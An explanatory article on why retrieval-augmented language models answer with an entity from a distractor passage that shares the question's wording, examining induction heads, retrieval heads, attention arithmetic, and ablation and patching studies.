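# Why language models copy the wrong entity from a retrieved passage that matches the question's wording

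## How a language model copies a name from a retrieved passage

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages from a collection of documents and adds them to a language model's prompt, the text the model takes as input, before the model answers a question. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, used the name for models that combine the facts held in their parameters after training with an outside store of text. RAG tends to make answers more factual because the model can draw on a document instead of relying only on its parameters. It also adds names, dates and places that do not answer the question, and the model sometimes gives one of these instead of the right answer.

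The gold passage is the passage in the prompt that contains the correct answer. A distractor passage does not answer the question but contains an entity (a person, a place, a film) that could pass for the answer. The error studied here occurs when the prompt includes the gold passage but the model answers with an entity from a distractor passage. Making up a name and ignoring the passages altogether are different errors. Small models often ignore their passages. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) classified 2,588 wrong answers from four models of up to 7 billion parameters, all given a passage containing the answer. For every model, at least 61 per cent of the wrong answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage.

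Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a clear example of the narrower error. They asked Falcon-3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, which film has the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distractor passage after it mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* only to describe the film's connection to the song as a popular misconception, yet the model answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". When the distractor was a milder passage about other Willie Nelson songs in other films, the model answered correctly. Of the two distractors, only the misleading one repeated the song's title, which is consistent with shared wording causing the error. But that passage also linked the wrong film to the song, which might be enough to cause the error on its own. The researchers also had another language model write the passage to be misleading,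 so it was not an ordinary search result.

Larger commercial models make the same kind of mistake. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) placed a target fact among 100 to 1,000 sentences of a novel, together with decoy sentences that gave other values in the same phrasing. They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for the target value. GPT-4o erred in six of forty trials, each time giving a decoy value from the prompt. Because six errors are few and the researchers could not observe the model's attention scores, they do not claim that interference in attention is the only mechanism that could explain the errors.

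### An invented example

An invented prompt contains two passages about research institutes. The gold passage is "Maria Voss has led the Halden Institute since 2019." The distractor passage is "The director of the Holm Institute is Peter Lang." The prompt then ends with "The director of the Halden Institute is", and the model answers wrongly if it continues with "Peter Lang".

The prompt ends with "Institute is", and the distractor passage has the same two words directly before "Peter Lang". Such a repeated run of words is a matching phrase. The earlier words "The director of the" also match, so only the name of the institute differs. The gold passage has no comparable match, because it uses "has led" where the prompt uses "director" and names the person before the institute. It does share "the Halden Institute" with the end of the prompt, and that name determines the correct answer.

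A model handles this text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and a single space can change the split. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the example of "Ralph", which is one token when a space precedes it and two, "R" and "alph", when none does. A full name usually takes several tokens, and the model produces them one at a time. Whether the model names Voss or Lang therefore depends, in practice, on whether it produces "Maria" or "Peter" as the next token after "is". Once it has produced "Peter", "Lang" is the likely continuation regardless of the question.

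### From scores to a copied name

Language models of this kind are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. At each token position, the network keeps a vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as a numerical code for the token, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel between layers that does no processing itself. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

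Layers contain feed-forward blocks, which work on one position at a time, and attention heads, which move information between positions. A name can thus travel from a passage to the answer only through attention heads. In the example, the position that matters is the final "is". One head there works as follows:

1. The head multiplies the vector at "is" by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector at every position so far, "is" included, by another learned matrix to get a key for each.
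2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by a constant. The result is one score per position.
3. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one.
4. A further matrix turns the vector at each position into a value. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds them up.
5. A last matrix converts the sum into the form of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the vector at "is".

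Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, put the same steps into two formulas, here in slightly simplified notation:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of [ (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / √d ]

output(i) = sum over j ≤ i of weight(i, j) · x_j W_V W_O

Here x_i is the residual stream at the current position i, x_j is the residual stream at a position j no later than i, d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the four W's are the learned query, key, value and output matrices.

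Softmax divides a fixed total of attention among the positions, so a higher weight for one name leaves less for the others. If "Peter" scores two points higher than "Maria", its weight is about 7.4 times as large (e squared), whatever the other scores are. The number of tokens also matters. If ten other tokens have exactly the same score as the right name, the right name gets at most one eleventh of the weight. Ghaffari and colleagues assume a single decisive item and N distractors whose scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that the decisive item's score must grow roughly as σ√(2 log N) for accuracy to stay high. This growth is slow, since going from 100 distractors to 10,000 raises this leading term by about 40 per cent. Real heads do not meet the assumptions exactly, and a real model has many heads, so the theorem helps explain why distractors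 make copying harder but cannot predict how often a given model will fail.

The final residual stream vector is the sum of everything the model's components have written to it, and the logits are a linear function of that vector, apart from a rescaling step. Researchers can therefore compute how much each head contributed directly to the logit of "Peter" and how much to that of "Maria". They usually work with the difference between the two, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a head that raises both names' logits equally does not affect which name is more likely.

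### Matching and copying

The steps above fall into two parts. Queries and keys form what Elhage and colleagues call the query-key circuit, which determines where the head reads. Values and the output matrix form the output-value circuit, which determines what the head does with the token it has read. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates the division with the name "Aunt Sally". When "Aunt" appears again, the query-key circuit matches it with the first "Aunt" so that the head attends to the "Sally" that followed. The output-value circuit then writes "Sally" into the residual stream at the current position.

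Elhage and colleagues worked this out on toy transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. In their one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads were copiers, meaning that their output-value circuits raised, on average, the logit of whatever token the head attended to. That count relies on a summary statistic, which they do not treat as proof for any single head. They also found a kind of error that a head's two-part design makes hard to avoid. A head that raises the probability of both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also raise "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind", because once the attention weight is fixed, the attended token has the same effect on the output regardless of why the head attended to it.

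In the Halden Institute example, too, a copying head that puts most of its weight on "Peter" raises the logit of "Peter". Its output-value circuit does this whether or not Lang runs the right institute. In a deeper model, however, the vector at "Peter" encodes more than the word itself. Earlier heads may have added information about the Holm Institute to it, and a later head's key can include that information. A query for the director of Halden could then give "Peter" a low score because the key links it to the wrong institute.

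Word order makes this harder for the gold passage. A position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. "Peter" comes after "Holm Institute", so its vector can carry the connection. "Maria" comes before "Halden Institute", and since nothing earlier in the prompt mentions Halden, no layer can write the connection into the vector at "Maria". The model has to store the connection at a later position, such as "Institute" or "2019", and use it from there to retrieve the name. Researchers call such an internal link between entities that belong together a binding. The example therefore gives the gold passage two disadvantages, different wording and different order, and a careful experiment would have to vary them separately.

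Queries also depend on earlier layers, because a head at the final "is" builds its query from a vector that those layers have already shaped. If they have written the wrong target into that vector, the head will attend to "Peter" and copy it while working exactly as it does when the answer is right. The attention pattern alone would look the same if the head had ignored the target and matched the words "Institute is". Explanations of the error differ on which of these happened, and one of them doesn't require a specific match at all.

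### Switching components off and swapping their values

Attention weights are weak evidence of what caused an answer. A head may put a large weight on a token whose value vector is small, in which case little from that token reaches the residual stream. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing something inside the model and running it again.

Ablation means switching off a component, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts, to see what depends on it. If ablating one head changes the model's answer from "Peter Lang" to "Maria Voss", that head helped cause the error.

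Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with its value from another run, to see what information it carries. Suppose a model answers the Halden prompt correctly. A researcher runs a second prompt, identical except that its last sentence is about the Holm Institute. The researcher then copies the residual stream at the final "is", at one layer, from the Holm run into the Halden run. If the answer changes to "Peter Lang", the vector at that layer carried the information that determines which of the two people the model names. This shows where a wrong target could be represented, but not whether one is there when the model errs on an unmodified prompt. To test that, a researcher could patch from a correct run into a failed one and check whether the model then gives the right answer.

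Ferrando and colleagues describe known weaknesses in both methods. Setting a component's output to zero may give the rest of the network an input that never occurs in normal use, so the damage may reflect that unusual input more than the component's role. Later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, which makes an important head look unnecessary. Patching also requires pairs of prompts that differ only in the property being tested, which leads researchers to use templates. For example, in *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) built 15 sets of templated tasks in which any question fits any context from the same set and every answer is a single token. Real search results are rarely this uniform. Both methods also need access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can apply them to open models but not to a hosted one such as GPT-4o. As a result, most of the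 causal evidence about copying errors comes from small open models on templated prompts.

### Four accounts of the wrong answer

According to the induction account, the model produces "Peter Lang" because an induction head, the kind studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), matches the final words of the prompt to the same words in the distractor passage and copies what followed them there. The retrieval-head account attributes the error to heads that, when the model answers from a long context, often attend most to the token it is producing. Here, they attend to the distractor passage instead of the gold passage. The selection account places the mistake before any copying, in the request, which is the model's internal representation of what the question asks it to find. Variengien and Winsor locate the request in the middle layers, so later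 layers fetch the wrong person even though they work correctly. According to the entrainment account, a token's logit rises simply because the token appeared earlier in the prompt, so the logit of "Peter" rises whether or not the words around it resemble the question.

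## The induction account: copying what followed the same words earlier

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report that about 60 per cent of the tokens in a popular training corpus have already appeared in the 4,000 or so tokens before them. If "Privet" was followed by "Drive" once, "Drive" is a good guess the next time "Privet" appears. Training therefore rewards a model for copying whatever came after the same words earlier, and induction heads do this. The copied word is usually right, but on the induction account, "Peter Lang" is a case where copying gave the wrong answer.

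### How two heads copy a continuation

The routine needs two attention heads in different layers. In the Halden Institute example, they act on the distractor passage, "The director of the Holm Institute is Peter Lang", in four steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token's identity into the current position. The vector at "Peter" now holds a record that "is" came before it.
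2. In a later layer, an induction head at the final "is" of the prompt builds a query from the token "is".
3. The induction head's keys contain the records from step 1. The key at "Peter" matches the query, so "Peter" gets a high attention score.
4. The head's output-value circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Peter".

Researchers call the connection between steps 1 and 3 K-composition, because the output of one head becomes part of another head's keys. A single layer cannot do this, because before any attention the vector at "Peter" holds no information about the word before it. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture to let each head mix the key at one position with the key at the previous position. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads and barely improve at using earlier text, but a one-layer model with this change made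 the same sudden improvement that deeper models make.

The match in step 3 depends on what came before "Peter" and hardly at all on "Peter" itself. "Maria" opens the gold passage, so the record at "Maria" holds only the last token before that passage, perhaps a line break. Nothing in that record would make the head attend to "Maria".

Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different route in GPT-2. In this route, the earlier head works at the current position, where it finds the previous "is" and copies that token's position in the sequence. The later head then shifts that position forward by one. Both routes end at "Peter", so we can't tell from the answer alone which one a model used.

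The simplest induction heads match one token. This works poorly in a long prompt, because a head that matches only "is" will spread its attention over every word that follows an "is". Olsson and colleagues often observed heads that loosely match several preceding tokens. For such a head, earlier layers must also bring information about the words before the final "is" into the query, so that the query and the keys both cover several tokens.

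### Two scores for finding induction heads

A large model has a thousand or more heads, and the induction heads are not labelled. Olsson and colleagues identify them by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Ordinary text would be a poor test, since a head might attend to a word just because it fits the sentence, whereas in a random sequence only the repetition helps to predict the next token.

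The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends. The researchers drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated the sequence four times. At each token they measured how much attention the head gave to the tokens that had followed the same token in earlier repeats, and they averaged the results. In the sequence "A B C D A B C D", for example, the score at the second "B" is the attention that goes to the first "C". For a sequence of N tokens that appears twice, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write the average as a formula:

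score = 1/(N − 1) · sum over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1 of a(i, i − N + 1)

Here a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. A score of 1 would mean that the head always put all its attention on the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence.

The copying score measures how strongly a head promotes the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues fed the model 25 random tokens, took what the head added to the residual stream and converted it directly into logits. They subtracted the average and set negative values to zero, so that only increases counted. They then calculated the attended token's share of the total increase across the tokens in the sequence and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1.

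In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores, meaning that they attend to the repeated continuation without promoting it. A study that ranks heads by prefix matching alone may therefore include some that do not copy. Both scores are also measured on random tokens, and heads may behave differently on a question about institutes. Researchers disagree about how much a head must do to count as an induction head.

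### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose an induction head compares the last three tokens of the prompt with the three tokens before each candidate name, and adds 2 to its attention score for every match. The prompt ends with "Halden Institute is". (The example treats each of these words as one token.) Before "Peter" the distractor passage has "Holm Institute is", which matches in two places, so "Peter" scores 4. Nothing before "Maria" matches, so "Maria" scores 0. Counting only these two positions, the softmax gives "Peter" a weight of

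e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 55.6 ≈ 0.98

Suppose the gold passage had used the question's wording: "The director of the Halden Institute is Maria Voss." All three tokens match, and "Maria" scores 6 against 4. Its weight is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴), or about 88 per cent. The distractor passage is the same in both prompts, so the head switched names because the wording of the gold passage changed.

The effect of additional distractors depends on whom they name. Each distractor that scores 4 has about a seventh of the weight of "Maria". If eight passages all name Peter Lang, their weights add up on a single token and narrowly exceed the weight of "Maria". If ten passages name ten different people, they take more weight from "Maria" in total, but no other name comes close to her weight.

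| Passages in the prompt | Score of "Maria" | Score of each wrong name | Weight on "Maria" | Weight on wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold paraphrased, one distractor | 0 | 4 | 2% | 98% on "Peter" |
| Gold in the question's wording, one distractor | 6 | 4 | 88% | 12% on "Peter" |
| Gold in the question's wording, eight distractors naming Peter | 6 | 4 | 48% | 52% on "Peter" |
| Gold in the question's wording, ten distractors naming ten people | 6 | 4 | 42% | about 6% on each |

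Suppose the head adds 5 to a name's logit when it gives that name its full weight. In the first row, it adds 4.9 to "Peter" and 0.1 to "Maria", so the other components would have to favor "Maria" by more than 4.8 to reverse the order. With eight distractors naming Peter, it adds 2.6 to "Peter" and 2.4 to "Maria", and a small contribution from any other component could reverse the order.

The figures depend on the invented numbers. If every match added 4 instead of 2, it would take 55 passages naming Peter to outweigh one gold passage in the question's wording. The example also ignores every other token in the prompt. With 500 more tokens that each score 0, "Peter" would get only about 10 per cent of the weight in the first row, though still 55 times as much as "Maria". Some real heads concentrate their attention much more than this one. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an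 Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured prefix-matching scores as high as 0.98 in Meta's open model Llama-3-8B.

How far back the head compares matters more than any of these numbers. "Halden" is the only word that distinguishes the two institutes, and it is third from the end. A head that compares only two tokens matches "Institute is" before both names and gives them equal weight, even when the gold passage repeats the question's wording exactly. Such a head could never favour "Maria", and it could favour "Peter" when the gold passage is paraphrased.

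### What small models show

The main studies of induction heads used ordinary text, classification examples and strings of random words. They can establish that the heads exist, that a model's output depends on them, and that they respond to wording. These findings make the account plausible, but the studies did not give a model retrieved passages and count the answers it took from the wrong one.

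Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. To estimate how well each model used earlier text, they measured how much better it predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this advantage jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error). Induction heads formed during the same period. They may not have caused the jump, because other mechanisms that need two layers might appear at the same time.

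Their ablations are stronger evidence. They switched off one head at a time while holding all attention patterns fixed, so later heads still attended to the same places. In small models without feed-forward blocks, almost all the advantage came from induction heads. They did not run these ablations on the full-scale models, where the evidence remains correlational.

One of their examples resembles the error. In the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. As induction heads formed, the model got worse at predicting "Potter" there, because the repeated "Mrs" led it to expect the first token of "Dursley" instead. But this is one token in one passage, there was no question to answer, and the researchers did not ablate any heads to see whether the prediction of "Potter" improved.

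Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His group studied two-layer models without feed-forward blocks. They replaced a head's attention with an idealised version of what the head was thought to do, then measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head was recovered. For the previous-token head, perfect attention to the preceding token recovered 99 per cent of the loss. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact one-token matches recovered about 65 per cent, and adding two-token matches recovered a further 10 per cent.

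About a quarter of the induction head's effect remained unexplained even in a very small model. An Alignment Forum post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, reports a similar result from a different test on a two-layer model. A simple hypothesis similar to the original paper's explained 35 per cent of the loss, and a somewhat more general one explained 89 per cent. In the worked example, when both passages use the question's wording, the two institutes are tied under both one-token and two-token matching. If larger models match no more than two tokens back, induction heads could help to cause the error but could not correct it without information from elsewhere.

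In their models with 24 and 40 layers, Olsson and colleagues found most induction heads in the first half of the network. Heads that early might act before the model has fully processed the question's meaning, leaving them little to match except its words. But in the four model families that Bajaj and colleagues examined, the heads behind this kind of copying were spread throughout the network, and ablating them in only the upper or lower half had less effect than ablating the same number across both halves.

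### Ablation in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova extended the causal test to models of a more practical size, Llama-3-8B and the open model InternLM2-20B. They ranked all heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the output of the top 1 or 3 per cent with its average over unrelated text. In Llama-3-8B, this was about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads. For comparison, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

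In one task, the model saw ten labelled examples and then had to label a new one. Strings that repeated a pair of letters, such as "X H X H", had the label "Foo", and random strings had the label "Bar". The intact Llama-3-8B was right 91.3 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 59.7 per cent with the top 1 per cent of induction heads ablated, and to 51.5 per cent, about the level of guessing, with the top 3 per cent ablated. Ablating the same proportions of random heads reduced its accuracy only to 85.9 and 79.7 per cent. InternLM2-20B's accuracy fell less, from 88.1 to 73.4 per cent with the top 1 per cent of induction heads ablated, but ablating 1 per cent of heads at random lowered its accuracy by barely a percentage point.

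A head may do several things, so ablating it does not show which one mattered. Crosbie and Shutova therefore also left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction requires, which goes from each token to the tokens that followed earlier tokens of the same kind. Blocking this attention in the top 1 per cent of heads brought Llama-3-8B down to 65.3 per cent on the letter-pair task, so most of the damage came from losing the induction pattern.

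In InternLM2-20B, accuracy was 61.2 per cent when the researchers blocked the pattern in the top 3 per cent of heads, but 72.5 per cent when they removed those heads altogether. They take this as a sign that the heads depend on the pattern. The reason may be softmax, which forces a head that cannot attend to its usual target to put its full weight elsewhere. The head may then copy the wrong material, whereas an ablated head contributes only an average. If so, an induction head could do more harm than no head at all when it has nothing useful to match, which is nearly the case when the gold passage is paraphrased.

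These results show that heads found with random tokens also affect the answers of billion-parameter models, but they do not show that shared wording causes those heads to copy from the wrong passage. In another task, the model labelled pairs of words by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal, and no example in the prompt shared a word with the test pair. Ablating the top 3 per cent of induction heads still cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 99.4 to 69.4 per cent, while ablating random heads left it at 98.3. The induction heads evidently matter even when there are no repeated words to match. If ablating them corrected a wrong answer, that would suggest they helped cause the error, but something other than a matching phrase might have triggered them.

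Crosbie and Shutova add that their method cannot rule out other mechanisms, because it disables only one part of the network at a time. They also selected heads by prefix matching alone, without a copying score.

### Word order and the strength of the match

Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) provide evidence from linguistics that wording itself makes a difference. *France or Spain or Germany or France* studies sentences that name the same option twice. In the main example, Mary will study philosophy "in France or Spain" or mathematics "in Germany or France". The next sentence begins "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or", and the natural completion is "France". The researchers varied the order of the names in the first sentence and kept the second the same.

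An induction head should be sensitive to this change. The prompt ends with "Germany or", and those words come directly before "France" if the first sentence has "Germany or France", but not if it has "France or Germany", which means the same thing. Across 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, the order of this second pair had more influence than the order of the first pair or the order of the two halves of the sentence. In the larger models, a match in all three respects mattered more than a match in any one alone. Order had no significant effect on human participants, who supplied the repeated name in 62.1 per cent of trials when the second pair matched and in 58.2 per cent when it did not.

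The researchers then examined the nine heads in Llama2-7B, an older Meta model, that earlier work had found most important for repeating sentences. These heads attended strongly to the second "France" when the order of the second pair matched, and much less when the order was reversed. This is the closest parallel to the contrast between a paraphrased and an unparaphrased gold passage, because the fact stays in the prompt and only its wording changes. However, Boguraev and colleagues did not ablate these heads, so the only evidence is their attention patterns.

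A further experiment shows that the heads had access to more than the words themselves. The researchers used a sentence that linked one "France" to physics and the other to mathematics, then patched the vector for each into a later, ambiguous "France". Each vector made the matching word, "physics" or "math", more likely. The vectors therefore carried a binding between the country and the subject, which could steer a head away from "Peter". Surface order strongly affected the heads, but repetition alone did not make them attend to a repeated name in this way in control prompts, where a plain list repeated a country without offering alternatives.

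### The objection that induction heads also prevent the error

Two studies from the same group suggest that a model without induction heads confuses passages more often, at least for strings of random words. This is the opposite of what one might expect if induction heads copy from the wrong passage.

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 common English words in random order and then repeated one word from the middle. They averaged the predictions over 5,000 reorderings to remove the effects of meaning. Instruction-tuned versions of the open models Mistral, Qwen and Gemma gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated one, as an induction head would. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores weakened this preference. In Qwen, the probability of the following word was 0.0042 with one head ablated and 0.0002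 with 100 ablated. In Mistral, it fell from 0.043 to 0.014. Llama's preference was slight to begin with, and ablation barely changed it.

Ablating random heads usually raised the probability of the following word. One explanation the researchers offer is that other heads counteract this copying in the intact model. If so, a wrong answer could come either from those heads failing or from an induction head matching too strongly.

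The researchers also tested Llama and Qwen on a task with a correct answer. The models saw lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and then had to reproduce a new list, so copying what came next was correct. Ablating induction heads hurt their performance more than ablating random heads.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested a closer analogue of competing passages in a companion study, *Beyond Semantics*. They placed five short sequences 200 tokens apart in a long string of random tokens. Each sequence consisted of a unique cue, a token shared by all five, and a unique target. With single letters standing for tokens, the five might be "BAH", "CAF", "XAM", "GAD" and "RAP". The prompt then ended with one cue and the shared token, such as "XA", for which the correct continuation was "M".

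This has the same structure as the worked example in which both passages use the question's wording. The shared "A" corresponds to "Institute is", and the cue "X" to "Halden". A head that matches only "A" has five equally good places to copy from, and only a head that also uses "X" can pick out "M". The four transformer models mostly gave the correct target the highest probability, but there were often smaller peaks at the other four targets, which the researchers interpret as interference from the shared token.

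Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores often increased the interference, spreading probability from the correct target to the targets of other sequences. Ablating random heads generally had less effect, although removing 50 or 100 of them sometimes disturbed the predictions considerably. The high-scoring heads had therefore been helping the models keep similar sequences apart, which a model must do when a distractor passage resembles the gold passage.

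Some caution applies to both studies. The ranking of heads may not isolate a distinct group. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3 per cent of heads in Llama-3-8B had prefix-matching scores of 0.3 or more, while Bajaj and colleagues report an average score of 0.34 across the heads of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, with little variation. If most heads score alike, the top 100 differ little from the rest. The effects are also small in absolute terms. In a simpler test in *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj and colleagues repeated one token with a different successor each time. Ablating induction heads lowered the successors' average probability more than random ablation did in 13 of 16 comparisons, but the median difference was about 0.00004.

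Even if the objection is accepted, it rules out only a crude version of the account, in which induction heads do nothing but cause errors. In the worked example, the same head favours "Peter" when the gold passage is paraphrased and "Maria" when it is not. In the test with five sequences, the correct sequence always repeated the final cue exactly, so matching could lead to the right answer. Neither study tested a paraphrased gold passage, which removes that advantage. The results do mean that error counts before and after ablation would be hard to interpret, because ablation could remove both wrong and right copies. A more informative experiment would ablate the heads on two sets of prompts, one with a paraphrased gold passage and one where it uses the question's wording, and count errors in each set separately. On the induction account, ablation should correct answers in the first set and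 cause errors in the second.

The experiment would have to look inside the model, not just at its answers, because a model can copy the continuation of a matching phrase without induction heads. Bajaj and colleagues found the same tendency to predict what followed a repeated token in Mamba, which has no attention heads and instead carries a compressed running summary of the text.

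## The retrieval-head account: fixing on the wrong part of a long context

Researchers identify induction heads by running models on random tokens, with no question to answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to retrieval-augmented generation, in which models answered a question from a long text. They recorded which heads attended to the words of the answer as the model produced them. A small share of heads did this often, and the researchers called these retrieval heads. On the retrieval-head account, the model answers "Peter Lang" because these heads attend to the wrong passage.

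### The needle test and the retrieval score

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, the researchers insert one sentence, the needle, into a long unrelated text, the haystack, and then ask a question that only the needle answers. In their main example, the needle describes eating a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out as the best thing to do in San Francisco. They checked by hand that the model could not answer from its training alone, so a correct answer had to come from the needle.

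As the model produces each token of its answer, a head gets credit for that token if it meets two conditions:

1. The token that the model is producing belongs to the needle.
2. The position with the head's highest attention weight lies inside the needle and holds that same token.

The retrieval score is the share of the needle for which the head gets credit:

retrieval score of head h = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

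Here k is the set of tokens in the needle, and g_h is the set of tokens for which head h met the conditions.

Suppose the needle is "Maria Voss has led the Halden Institute since 2019." It has ten tokens, counting each word and the full stop as one, and the model repeats all of them. When the model produces "Maria", "Voss", "Halden" and "2019", one head's highest attention weight falls on the same word in the needle. When it produces "the", the highest weight falls on a "the" elsewhere in the haystack, and for the other five tokens it falls on the first token of the prompt. Neither case earns credit, so the head's score on this test is 4/10, or 0.4.

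Wu and colleagues ran three sets of questions, needles and haystacks, each at 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and with the needle at ten depths, for about 600 tests per model. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score exceeded 0.1. The head in the example would qualify if it scored 0.4 in 200 tests and zero in the other 400, for an average of 0.13. A head that copied one or two tokens in every test could have the same average, so the threshold groups together heads that behave quite differently. In a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long texts, 12 heads copied at least one token of the needle in every context, while weaker heads responded only to certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park".

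The score records only attention, although the researchers describe it as a measure of copying. Unlike the copying score that Olsson and colleagues used, it does not measure whether a head raises the attended token's logit, so ablation is needed to show that these heads affect the answer.

### A few heads, which related models share

The researchers tested open models with at least 6 billion parameters from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families. Between 45 and 73 per cent of heads scored zero, and only 3 to 6 per cent exceeded the threshold. Fewer than 1 per cent scored above 0.5.

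This share may depend on how a model's designers divide it into heads. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares models of the same size that have either many narrow heads or fewer wide ones. The models with wide heads retrieved better from long texts. They had fewer heads overall but about as many retrieval heads, so retrieval heads made up a larger share of the total.

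Models derived from the same base model mostly use the same retrieval heads. The correlation between the heads' scores was 0.84 for Llama-2-7B and its long-text version, 0.87 for Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 for Mistral-7B and Mixtral, a larger model presumably built from it. Between families the correlation was close to zero, but we can infer little from this because the numbering of heads is arbitrary in separately trained models. The high correlations within families suggest that retrieval heads form during the original training and that later fine-tuning changes them only slightly.

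In the long-text version of Llama-2-7B, accuracy on the needle test was 63.6 per cent with the top 20 retrieval heads ablated, compared with 94.7 per cent with 20 random heads ablated. In all three models tested, ablating 50 retrieval heads, about 5 per cent of the total, lowered the needle score below 50, while ablating 50 random heads did much less damage.

In the published version of the study, which has the same title, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on a more ordinary task, answering questions about paragraphs from news articles. They chose recent articles so that the model could not know the answers from training, and had GPT-4 write a question and answer for each paragraph. They measured F1, which reflects how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. The intact model scored 55.7. With 50 retrieval heads ablated it scored 47.5, and with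 100 ablated it scored 32.3. Ablating the same numbers of random heads gave 56.7 and 55.4. The researchers report reductions of 9.2 and 23.1 per cent, but these figures are the differences in F1 points between ablating retrieval heads and ablating random heads.

The lower scores show that the model needs these heads to extract answers, but an F1 score cannot show what went wrong in each case. The model may have copied a name from elsewhere in the text, left out part of the answer, or invented an answer.

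### Wrong extraction

Wu and colleagues sorted failures on the needle test into three types. In incomplete retrieval, the model gives only part of the needle, such as Dolores Park without the sandwich. In hallucination, it makes something up, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. In wrong extraction, it copies irrelevant material from the haystack. Answering "Peter Lang" is a wrong extraction.

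When the researchers ablated heads with scores above 0.4, the model began to give incomplete answers, because each of the weaker heads that remained recovered only a fragment. Hallucinations became more common as they ablated more heads. During hallucinations, the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first tokens of the prompt. Researchers call these tokens an attention sink because a head often attends to them when it finds nothing useful elsewhere.

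Wrong extraction occurred in models with no heads ablated. The 2024 version describes the retrieval heads in these cases as "active but focused on incorrect sections", and the 2025 version says much the same. Neither version reports how often this happened or illustrates the attention patterns behind it, so the central observation of the retrieval-head account rests on a sentence of description. Both versions do illustrate the attention patterns behind incomplete retrieval and hallucination, which they call typical errors.

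The retrieval score does not measure how often a head copies from the distractor passage, because it counts only tokens copied from the needle. If the model produces "Peter" while a head attends most to "Peter" in the distractor passage, the head scores zero, just as it would if it attended most to the first token of the prompt. A researcher could compute the same score for tokens in the distractor passage, then compare the two scores on prompts that the model answers correctly and incorrectly.

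The ablations also showed that models need retrieval heads to give right answers, but they didn't test the account's claim that the same heads produce certain wrong ones. Even if ablating the heads removed a wrong answer such as "Peter Lang", explaining what misdirected them would still require one of the other accounts.

### How retrieval heads differ from induction heads

Induction heads and retrieval heads both attend to the token that the model is about to produce, so they could be the same heads under two names. However, different tests identify them. The prefix-matching score requires an earlier occurrence of the current token and doesn't depend on what the model produces. The retrieval score is measured on ordinary prose and doesn't require an earlier match, but the head's highest attention weight must fall on the token that the model produces.

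An induction head can pass the retrieval test. When the model repeats the ten-token needle about Maria Voss, it has to find "Maria" from the question, but each later token continues a sequence already in the needle. An induction head that matches on several preceding words could attend correctly for those nine tokens and score 0.9. A head that found only "Maria" would score 0.1, which does not exceed the threshold. Yet "Maria" is the token that determines whether the model answers from the gold passage or the distractor passage. A high retrieval score is therefore weak evidence that a head can locate the right passage.

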